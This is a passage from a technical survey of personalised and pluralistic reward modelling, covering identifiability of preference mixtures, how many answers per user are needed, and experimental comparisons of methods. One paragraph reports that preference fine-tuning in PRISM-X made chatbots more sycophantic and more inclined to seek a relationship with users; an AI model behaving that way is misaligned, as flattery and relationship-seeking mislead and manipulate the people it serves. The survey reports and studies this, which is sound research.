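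This four-point gap depends entirely on the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so the average of its values at 1 and 3 is lower than its value at 2. If the curve were a straight line over this range, the two populations would produce the same votes again. If it bent upwards, perhaps because people overlook moderate differences but notice large ones, the gap would reverse. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 for differences of 1, 2 and 3, A would beat C 70% of the time in the A-with-C population and beat D 75% of the time. A developer who assumed logistic noise would take these votes as evidence for the A-with-D population, and would pick the wrong option when choosing between C and D for people who like A.

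Anonymous votes can still show that people differ, even if the curve is unknown. Fang and colleagues describe a rule that holds whenever everyone has the same reward function and the probability of a choice depends only on the reward difference and rises with it. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* must beat *c* by at least the larger of the two margins. In the earlier example where Borda count put the majority's favourite second, *a* beat *b* with 60% of the vote and *b* beat *c* with 90%, but *a* beat *c* with only 60%, when the rule requires at least 90%. No single reward function can produce these votes under any such curve. Passing the test does not show that people agree, because the evenly divided populations above also pass it. A failure may also come from uneven attention rather than differences in taste.

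### Strict and generic identifiability

Rankings contain more information than single picks. The usual model for them is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to any number of responses. A person picks their top response with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the next from the rest by the same rule, and so on.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study a population of k types in which each person ranks the same m responses once. They prove that the mixture is not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1, so three responses are too few for two types. Four or more are enough for two types, and they conjecture that 2k are enough for any number of types.

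The proof uses types that differ only in how much they like one response. Its formula gives an example in which people rank *a*, *b* and *c*, and nobody has a preference between *b* and *c*.

| Population | One type | Other type |
|---|---|---|
| Some people dislike *a* | 11 in 56 rank *a* first 10% of the time | 45 in 56 rank it first 50% of the time |
| Some people love *a* | 39 in 56 rank *a* first 30% of the time | 17 in 56 rank it first 70% of the time |

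An indifferent person would rank *a* first a third of the time. In both populations, *a* comes first in 42% of rankings, second in 30% and last in 28%. Even with unlimited rankings, a developer couldn't tell whether to protect a fifth of users from *a* or to make sure the 30% who love it get it.

This is a strict standard, because a single pair of matching populations is enough to make a model non-identifiable. Generic identifiability is a weaker standard that allows exceptions as long as they have zero volume among all possible combinations of types and shares, as a line has zero area on a plane. By this standard, Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of six or more responses identify k types if

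k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six responses allow two types, eight allow six and ten allow 24. With eight responses and six types, both theorems apply. Some mixtures have a double that produces the same rankings, but a mixture drawn at random has no chance of being one of them.

Zhao and colleagues apply their results to a 2008 study by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four types to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. A model with four types and five candidates fails the strict standard, and the generic theorem requires more than five candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, though the theorems don't show that such a set exists.

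People seldom rank every response. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that when they instead choose from sets of at most 2k − 1 responses, their choices don't strictly identify k types, however many responses there are in total. Strictly identifying two types therefore requires sets of at least four. This doesn't contradict the theorem on three-way choices, because that theorem requires known features that vary continuously, whereas here each response has its own reward for each type.

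Choices from sets of two, three and four responses do identify two types, partly because choices from sets of different sizes can reveal how people rank responses, even if different people choose from each set. If a developer removes *a* from a set of four, the share that picks *b* rises by the share of people who rank *a* first and *b* second. But identification again relies on the Plackett–Luce model of noise. Without noise, in both the A-with-C and A-with-D populations, half the people pick A from the full set of four and the other half pick B. The populations differ only in how each half orders its third and fourth choices.

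*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that ordinary, anonymous votes on all pairs of five or more responses generically identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types. Four responses aren't enough because they give only six pairs for seven unknowns. With one reward per type set to zero, the unknowns are three rewards for each type and the share of people in one type. Five responses give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

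Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because the equations aren't linear. The proof therefore uses algebraic geometry to show that if one suitably chosen example has a unique solution, apart from swapping the labels of the two types, then almost every mixture does. It then gives such an example, checked with computer algebra. Generic identifiability also holds for three-way choices and for full rankings, in both cases with at least four responses. None of these results covers more than two types.

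Two types with opposite rewards are among the exceptions, whatever their shares, because a mixture that includes some indifferent people can always produce the same votes. Chidambaram and colleagues call pairwise data fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. This is right for distributions of taste in general, but too strong for two types choosing among a fixed set of responses.

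Zero volume is not much reassurance in practice. Real populations aren't random draws, and a two-sided dispute can easily produce nearly opposite tastes. Mixtures close to an exception are also very hard to recover from finite data. Suppose the reward difference between *a* and *b* is 2 for half the people and −1.9 for the other half. The vote is then 50.5% to 49.5%, and distinguishing it from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 34,000 answers to this one question. Even then, the small lead could equally come from a slight preference that everybody shares.

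### Longer rankings in practice

Li and colleagues tested how ranking length affects the recovery of types. They gave each simulated response a score for each type, trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses, and measured how often it assigned new rankings to the correct type. The model recovered the types from longer rankings, but with two-response rankings, which are ordinary pairwise choices, it did no better than guessing when there were three or four types.

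The result fits the theorems, but longer rankings would help even if identifiability weren't a problem, because a ranking of eight responses contains 28 comparisons by one person, which makes that person easier to classify. Suppose the types are equally common, their scores are independent and choices contain no noise. Someone who already knew every type's scores could then match 58% of pairwise choices to the right type with three types and 47% with four, compared with 33% and 25% by guessing. Under these assumptions, the short rankings alone don't explain the failure, and the model hadn't learned the types. It remains unclear whether unlimited data would have helped, since EM can also fail by settling on a poor fit.

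Li and colleagues propose a way to lengthen rankings without asking people anything more. A language model generates extra responses, and the algorithm places them, in no particular order, below the ones people ranked. They prove that adding at least k extra responses makes a mixture of k types identifiable, provided each type gives the extra responses different scores. Tripling the length of rankings in this way improved performance by 4.6%.

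However, the proof assumes that the developer knows how often people would rank each possible selection of responses at the top, including selections that contain generated ones. The procedure never collects this information, because it always places the generated responses last. If people have compared only A and B, adding C and D at the bottom doesn't show whether those who like A prefer C or D. The method may still improve training, perhaps by teaching the model to score low-quality text lower.

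### How many linked answers are enough

Linking each person's answers shows which choices go together, but a few answers per person may still be consistent with several different populations. For example, suppose everyone answers the same question several times, with independent noise. In a leaning population, half the people pick *a* 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. In a mostly indifferent population, 18% of people always pick *a*, 18% always pick *b*, and 64% pick each option half the time.

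| Share of people who pick *a* every time | Leaning population | Mostly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers | 34% | 34% |
| Three answers | 26% | 26% |
| Four answers | 20.6% | 22.0% |

The difference appears only with the fourth answer. If p is a person's probability of picking *a*, then R repeated answers from each person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^R. A mixture of K types has K unknown probabilities on this question and K − 1 unknown shares, so identifying it takes 2K − 1 answers from each person. Three answers would be enough here if the developer knew that there were only two types.

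Identifying each individual's reward function requires many comparisons from that person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, a person's choice probabilities on d sufficiently different pairs determine all the weights. The log odds of each choice give a reward difference, so the d pairs give d linear equations for the d weights. But a single choice doesn't reveal a probability, so the person must answer far more than d questions. For a reward model with thousands of features, this is impractical unless users' reward functions share some structure.

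The usual shared structure is low rank, meaning that everyone's rewards are weighted sums of the same r base rewards. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, assume that users choose among a fixed list of items with Bradley–Terry noise. They prove that learning everyone's preferences takes about

r(1 + items/users)

answers from each user. The formula matches a count of the weights and base scores, with the users sharing the work of learning the base scores. With r = 5 and 1,000 items, it gives 55 answers each for 100 users, 10 each for 1,000 users and 5.5 each for 10,000 users.

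These figures show how the requirement scales, but they are not suitable as targets. They leave out an unspecified constant, and the number Park and colleagues prove sufficient is larger by the square of a logarithm, a factor of about 58 for 1,000 users and 1,000 items. The guarantee concerns average accuracy in predicting choices, so the estimates for an unusual user could still be poor. The formula also doesn't cover how much data a network needs to learn base rewards for a chatbot's responses.

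*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar bound for ideal-point models, in which users prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. Each response has d known features. Users have different ideal points but share a way of measuring distance, which gives some features more weight than others and allows features to interact. This shared measure has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknowns. Every user must give at least d answers, and K users must give at least d + D/K each on average. With ten features, D is 55, so a single user must give at least 65 answers, while 55 users must average at least 11 each. The questions must also cover at least D + d + 1 different responses, or 66 in this case.

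This bound assumes that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other. A pick reveals only which item is closer, so real users would have to answer more questions. Canal and colleagues also prove guarantees for noisy picks, but recovering ideal points then depends on assumptions about how people's answers vary.

In all these results, the number of answers needed from each user grows with the number of parameters that describe the user. Personalised reward models often work with far fewer answers. For example, Poddar and colleagues' chatbot experiments use eight comparisons per user. A user can answer a given set of eight comparisons in only 256 ways, so the encoder can produce at most 256 different descriptions of a user from that set. Most of the detail in a description must come from what the encoder learned about the training users.

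### What unlimited linked answers leave open

Suppose a developer could ask every user unlimited questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each user's choice probabilities would then determine all the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but two things would remain unknown.

Comparison data cannot identify the zero point of a reward scale, which can differ for each person and each prompt. Someone who finds both answers useless can make the same choices between them as someone who finds both excellent. Comparisons therefore show which of the available responses each user prefers, but not which users a chatbot serves badly.

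The other is the unit of reward. Let u be a person's utility and s the amount of noise in their answers, so that the probability of picking *a* over *b* is

σ((u(a) − u(b))/s).

Even unlimited answers determine only the ratio u/s, the strength of a preference relative to the person's noise. If a person's noise is the same for every comparison, the developer can still learn, for example, that this person's preference for *a* over *b* is twice as strong as their preference for *c* over *d*. This inference becomes unreliable if the person pays more attention to some comparisons than others. The developer cannot compare preference strengths between two people whose noise may differ.

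Differences in noise affect personalisation even when rewards are not averaged across people. Suppose two students value short answers over long ones by the same amount, a utility difference of 1, but one compares answers carefully, with a noise level of 0.5, and the other hastily, with a noise level of 2. Their fitted reward differences are 2 and 0.5. If the starting policy gives short and long answers equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy, is 0.5, the careful student's chatbot will favour short answers by 55 to 1 and the hasty student's by less than 3 to 1.

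When a developer combines people's rewards, the missing unit can reverse the result. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for the 80% of students with high incomes and 10 for the 20% with low incomes, so the average is 1.2. Suppose the high-income students answer carefully, with a noise level of 0.5, while the low-income students are less sure what the grant involves and have a noise level of 5. The fitted rewards are then −2 and 2, respectively. The developer knows which students want the information, but the average of the fitted rewards is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2, so a single policy for all students would leave the grant out.

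Rescaling every student's rewards to the same range doesn't solve the problem. If the better option is always worth 1 more than the other, the average becomes −0.6, because everyone's preference counts equally. To recover the true average of 1.2, the developer would need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as how much money each group of students would lose by not hearing about the grant.

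## How the approaches compare in experiments

Poddar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two families, testing variational preference learning, a latent-variable method, against distributional preference learning and an ordinary reward model on the same tasks. Variational preference learning clearly performed best, but all the users were simulated, and much of its advantage came from the design of the language data. Later tests with real people show smaller gains.

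### The tests of variational preference learning

In the simplest test, four simulated annotators compared numbers. Each annotator's reward was the logarithm of a bell curve with its own centre, so each preferred numbers near that centre. The single reward model blended the four curves into one. The distributional model captured the variation in preferences but didn't separate the four peaks, while variational preference learning recovered each annotator's curve. The evidence consists of plots, with no measure of error.

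The robot tasks tested what happens when a robot acts on the learned rewards.

- In a maze, users wanted the robot to go to one of two places. The single and distributional models led it to the wrong goal, while the latent-variable method did about as well as a policy that knew the true goal. It also stayed ahead with ten possible goals.
- A robot arm had to put a box in the user's preferred spot. With the first two reward models it chose between the two spots at random.
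- A household robot had to put a bowl in one of five places. The single reward model settled on the desk, which most users ranked first. The latent-variable method served all five users better, and kept a clear lead when the researchers raised the number of users to 100.
- In the kitchen-tidying task, the first two models placed objects correctly when all users agreed where they belonged, but followed only one sorting rule for the rest.

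The researchers built two kinds of language dataset. In Pets, both types of user like descriptions of birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats, so they differ on one of the six possible pairings. In UltraFeedback-P, each simulated user judges by one quality. One version has a user who judges by helpfulness and a user who judges by honesty, and the other has four users. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly.

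| Dataset | Language model | Single reward | Distributional | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairings | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama 2 | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

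Poddar and colleagues also tested whether the latent-variable model loses accuracy when there is only one user and so nothing to personalise. They trained it and the ordinary model on the user from the four-user data who cares about honesty. The ordinary model scored 77.0% and the latent-variable model 77.2%. If the encoder had reliably identified all four users, and the other qualities were as easy to predict as honesty, accuracy with four users should have been close to 77%, as it was with two users, instead of the 61.5% in the table.

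Another test flipped some of the answers that the encoder received about each user. The latent-variable method still beat the others when a quarter of the answers were flipped, and longer lists of answers made it more robust. With half of them flipped, it did no better than a single reward model, as expected, because the answers then contain no information about the user.

Flipping a quarter of the answers at random is tolerable because several answers together can still identify the user. Suppose two users disagree on every question, and a program guesses which one is answering by counting how many answers fit each. With a quarter of the answers flipped, it guesses correctly 75% of the time from two answers and 93% of the time from eight. A 25% error rate is also roughly realistic, given how often people contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison. But the researchers flipped answers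 only at test time, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method learns from noisy training data.

### Why a distributional model cannot recover individuals

Poddar and colleagues say that distributional models have no mechanism to recover individual reward functions. Their argument is as follows, with one step added to complete it.

1. Each user has their own reward function.
2. A distributional model receives nothing about the user, so it predicts the same marginal distribution of utility for a response whoever is asking.
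3. Different sets of individual reward functions can have exactly the same marginal distributions.
4. Therefore even perfect marginal distributions would not determine anyone's reward function.

The argument is valid, and its premises are true of the method as Siththaranjan and colleagues designed it. Updating the distributions after a user has answered some questions wouldn't rescue the method, because the model treats the utilities of different responses as independent. If a student has repeatedly picked answers about scholarships, then under this assumption those choices are no evidence of whether the same student wants to read about the Pell Grant.

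Distributional models are designed to estimate the spread of opinion, and this conclusion doesn't imply that they do it badly. The conclusion also depends on the second premise, which would no longer hold if a developer added the user's earlier answers to the model's input. The predicted distribution would then represent the remaining uncertainty about that user, and the method would be a hybrid of the two families.

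### Whether the comparison was fair

The two-user UltraFeedback result looks like a heavy defeat for the distributional model, but no other result was possible. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either had no preference, leaving about 4,000 pairs that each user had labelled. On each of these pairs the helpfulness user picks one response and the honesty user picks the other. A model that doesn't know who is answering has to give both users the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% however good it is. (The 47.2% for Llama 2 is possible only if the test data didn't contain both users' labels for every pair.)

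Measuring how well the models predict the vote split would reverse the conclusion, because the true vote on every pair is even. A single reward model predicts that split perfectly if it gives the two responses equal rewards, and so does a distributional model if it gives them identical distributions, whether wide or narrow. An accuracy of 50% therefore does not show how well either model estimated the spread of opinion.

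The latent-variable model also had an advantage in its input, because it received up to eight of the user's earlier answers, and these were unusually informative. In Pets, all the earlier answers were comparisons of dogs with cats, so a rule that picked the same animal the user last chose would also have scored 100%. In the two-user data, the earlier answers came from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2, and the two users disagreed on every one. Each user answered consistently, so the encoder could memorise which user gives which answer. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to survey questions that a new user would have to answer. This is a reasonable way to deploy the method, but it is easier than learning from ordinary conversation.

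The experiment doesn't show whether the method did better because of its variational encoder or because it received users' answers, which a distributional model couldn't have used. Testing this would have required a rival that received the same answers, such as a language model with the answers in its prompt, or a reward model that assigns each user to the better-fitting of two types. The test still seems fair, because the method is designed to use those answers and deserves credit for using information that other methods discard.

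A fair test would also keep the pairs on which users agree, in their natural proportion, since a personalised model can lose accuracy on them by giving too much weight to a few answers. It would use the same base model and training comparisons for every method, and score both families on both tasks. A latent-variable model can predict a vote share by averaging its predictions over many users' vectors, and one could then compare that share with the distributional model's prediction and with the actual vote.

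### Tests with real people

Poddar and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is the lack of large datasets from diverse real users. A few datasets record who gave each answer, and benchmarks of personalised reward models now use them, though often alongside simulated users.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Only the Reddit summaries have human annotators. There are five, chosen the same way as in Park and colleagues' test. In Personal-LLM, the eight "users" are existing reward models. In P-SOUPS, the simulated users are designed to have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The table shows accuracy for five of the methods, all built on Llama 2, with the largest training sets.

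| Method | Reddit summaries (people) | Personal-LLM (simulated) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Variational preference learning | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Separate model for each user | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 68% | 88% | 86% |

Group preference optimisation feeds a user's earlier answers to a small transformer, which predicts the next one. The method that learns an embedding for each user together with a shared reward model beat the single reward model by 37 points on P-SOUPS but by only four on the human data. Variational preference learning showed no gain on the human data.

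Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the users disagree. Each of the five annotators agreed with the group's majority on 81–87% of pairs, so personalisation could add little. The single reward model's low accuracy may be a second reason. It was right on 64% of pairs, whereas always predicting the majority's choice would have been right on more than 80%. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to predict what the group preferred, which knowing the user doesn't fix.

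*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced PersonalRewardBench, which has many more people but far fewer answers from each. It draws on 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, with a median of seven comparisons each, and 723 participants in PRISM, with a median of 22. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses. On PRISM, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, variational preference learning predicted 58.2% of choices, group preference optimisation 56.5% and PAL, the ideal-point method, 54.2%. On Chatbot Arena, the margins of error were between four and six points, too wide to rank the three.

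These numbers are far below the 75% that variational preference learning reached with simulated users, but the benchmark is hard because it includes only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, and only prompts that another language model rated as open to personalisation. The judges may have disagreed on some pairs because tastes differ, and on others because the two responses are nearly equal.

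Later work has reused the benchmark, including *P-GenRM* (2026), whose reward model writes an evaluation before giving a score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite the name, finds that a description of the user helps reward models built on some language models but not others, and that larger models don't reliably personalise better. Similarly, in the PRISM results in *SynthesizeMe!*, telling a three-billion-parameter judge about the user's demographics raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0%, but a 70-billion-parameter judge went from 54.4% to 53.9%.

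Neither Dong and colleagues' study nor PersonalRewardBench includes a distributional model, so their results compare personalised methods with one another and with a single reward, but do not compare distributional approaches with clustering ones.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each of them talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences. The second was too, but it also learned an embedding for each participant, built as a weighted combination of shared components. The third received a description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model. Participants preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to the other two, but the individual embeddings improved only marginally on pooled training.

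This experiment tested chatbots rather than reward models, and it might understate what personalisation can do. Tastes may have changed in two years, and the original responses came from 2023 models limited to answers under 50 words. Kirk and colleagues also point out that pooled training can pick up some differences between people through their prompts. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, a model can learn the connection without knowing who is asking. Still, this test is the closest to actual use, and its result agrees with the small gain on the Reddit summaries.

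Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulation ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but it matched people's individual judgements far less consistently than people match their own. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. Results from simulated users may therefore be reasonable evidence of which method does better on average, but they are weak evidence that a method can recover a particular person's preferences, which is the main claim for latent-variable models.

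### How many answers, and from whom

Personalisation helps only when there are enough comparisons to make up for splitting the data between users. In Dong and colleagues' tests on the Reddit summaries, with 1,000 training comparisons, the single reward model scored 59%, the model with user embeddings 57% and the separate models 56%. With 10,000, the model with user embeddings scored 66%, against 60% for the single model. On Personal-LLM, where the simulated users are perfectly consistent, both personalised methods led by six points with only 1,000 comparisons. Few chatbot users will ever supply this much data, so *One Adapts to Any* (2026) sets a more realistic test. It limits the Reddit annotators to 100 or 150 training comparisons each, holds back half of the annotators as new users, and allows only 50 comparisons to adapt to each new user.

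For new users on Personal-LLM, group preference optimisation reached 83% after 30 answers and 85% after 100, the same as a separate model trained on the full dataset. The single reward model scored 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new user's answers lowered that to 71–73%. But these new users were again simulated, and group preference optimisation did worse than a single reward model on the real annotators.

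When each user supplies little data, clustering is a possible compromise between one shared policy and a policy for each user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulated users of walking and running robots into a few types. It uses a form of hard expectation–maximisation in which every user also has a small weight in the types they don't belong to, which prevents a type with few members from overfitting to them. When labels were few and noisy, the resulting policies served users better than either alternative.

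Averages can hide poor results for unusual users. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, and the methods' results differ most for this user.

| Method | Accuracy for the unusual user | Range for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 35% | 58–86% |
| Variational preference learning | 35% | 58–86% |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 57% | 83–95% |
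| Separate model for each user | 71% | 73–89% |
| Group preference optimisation | 81% | 46–84% |

The shared model with user embeddings performed best on average but did much worse for the unusual user than for the other users. Learning from other people's answers helps most when those people are similar to the user. Group preference optimisation did best for the unusual user but was wrong more than half the time for two other users.

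Variational preference learning scored the same as the single reward model, to the percentage point, for all eight users. Unless the published table contains a mistake, its latent vector probably had no effect, which would fit the posterior collapse that Kim and Kim found on other data. The method's large gains in the 2024 tests may therefore not carry over to a new dataset.

### Safety and general quality

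Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation damages a reward model's general abilities. They took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, fine-tuned it on each dataset and retested it. The table shows its accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts of the benchmark.

| Training | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
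| None (original model) | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Everyone's answers pooled | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
| Separate model for each user | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

They call the loss in the last row a "personalization tax", but the pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more in every column. On the Reddit summaries, its safety score fell to 87%, while the separate models averaged 93%. The loss seems to come from fine-tuning on these preferences, and labels that contradict one another may make it worse. Personalising the model reduced the loss.

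The same caution applies to PRISM-X, where fine-tuning made the chatbots more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People favoured these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. A developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out personalisation, because people liked a chatbot trained on pooled preferences almost as much as the personalised one.

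### Scoring the predicted split

All these tests ask whether a model predicts a person's choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead ask whether a set of reward functions reproduces the actual split of opinion. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, and its vote counts in proportion to its weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of votes matches the share of people who prefer that response. The error is the average of

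(predicted share − actual share)².

If reward functions with a combined weight of 0.7 favour *a*, and 60% of people prefer *a*, the squared error on that pair is 0.01. The method works with anonymous data, as long as several people judge each pair. It adds reward functions one at a time, training each on the part of the vote that the earlier ones did not account for.

Halpern and colleagues tested sets of up to eight reward functions on four datasets, three of them with human annotators. They compared the results with the lowest error that a single reward function could achieve if it always predicted 100% support for one response in a pair. It reaches that minimum by always picking the majority's choice, which gives an error of 0.16 on a pair with a 60–40 split. On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to get a lower error than this on new prompts.

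The limit isn't very demanding. Two reward functions with equal weights and opposite rankings predict an even split for every pair, without learning anything about people. If a share m of people side with the majority, this prediction has an error of (m − ½)², against (1 − m)² for the single function. The difference is

(1 − m)² − (m − ½)² = ¾ − m,

so predicting an even split everywhere beats the limit whenever the average majority is below 75%. In MultiPref it is 63% and in HelpSteer2 74%. The result on the Reddit summaries is more impressive, because the average majority there is 84% and hedging alone would lose.

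A Bradley–Terry model is also a stronger baseline than the limit suggests, because it predicts a probability rather than a unanimous vote. Trained on vote shares, it could predict 60% for a 60–40 pair and have no error. Halpern and colleagues don't make that comparison, or compare their method with distributional preference learning, which predicts a share for every pair and could be tested the same way. They count whole votes because each reward function is meant to train its own policy, and a policy mostly follows its reward function's ranking of responses.

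The test is also noisy when few people judge each pair. With n annotators and a true share of p, chance adds an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For an evenly divided population and MultiPref's four annotators, that is 0.0625. This noise affects every method equally on average, so it doesn't bias the ranking, but even a perfect model would appear to make errors.

A model can be calibrated to the vote and still predict the wrong distribution of utility, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to find a set of reward functions that fits the data. To check a predicted distribution directly, researchers would need many people to rate the same response on a scale they all understand in the same way.
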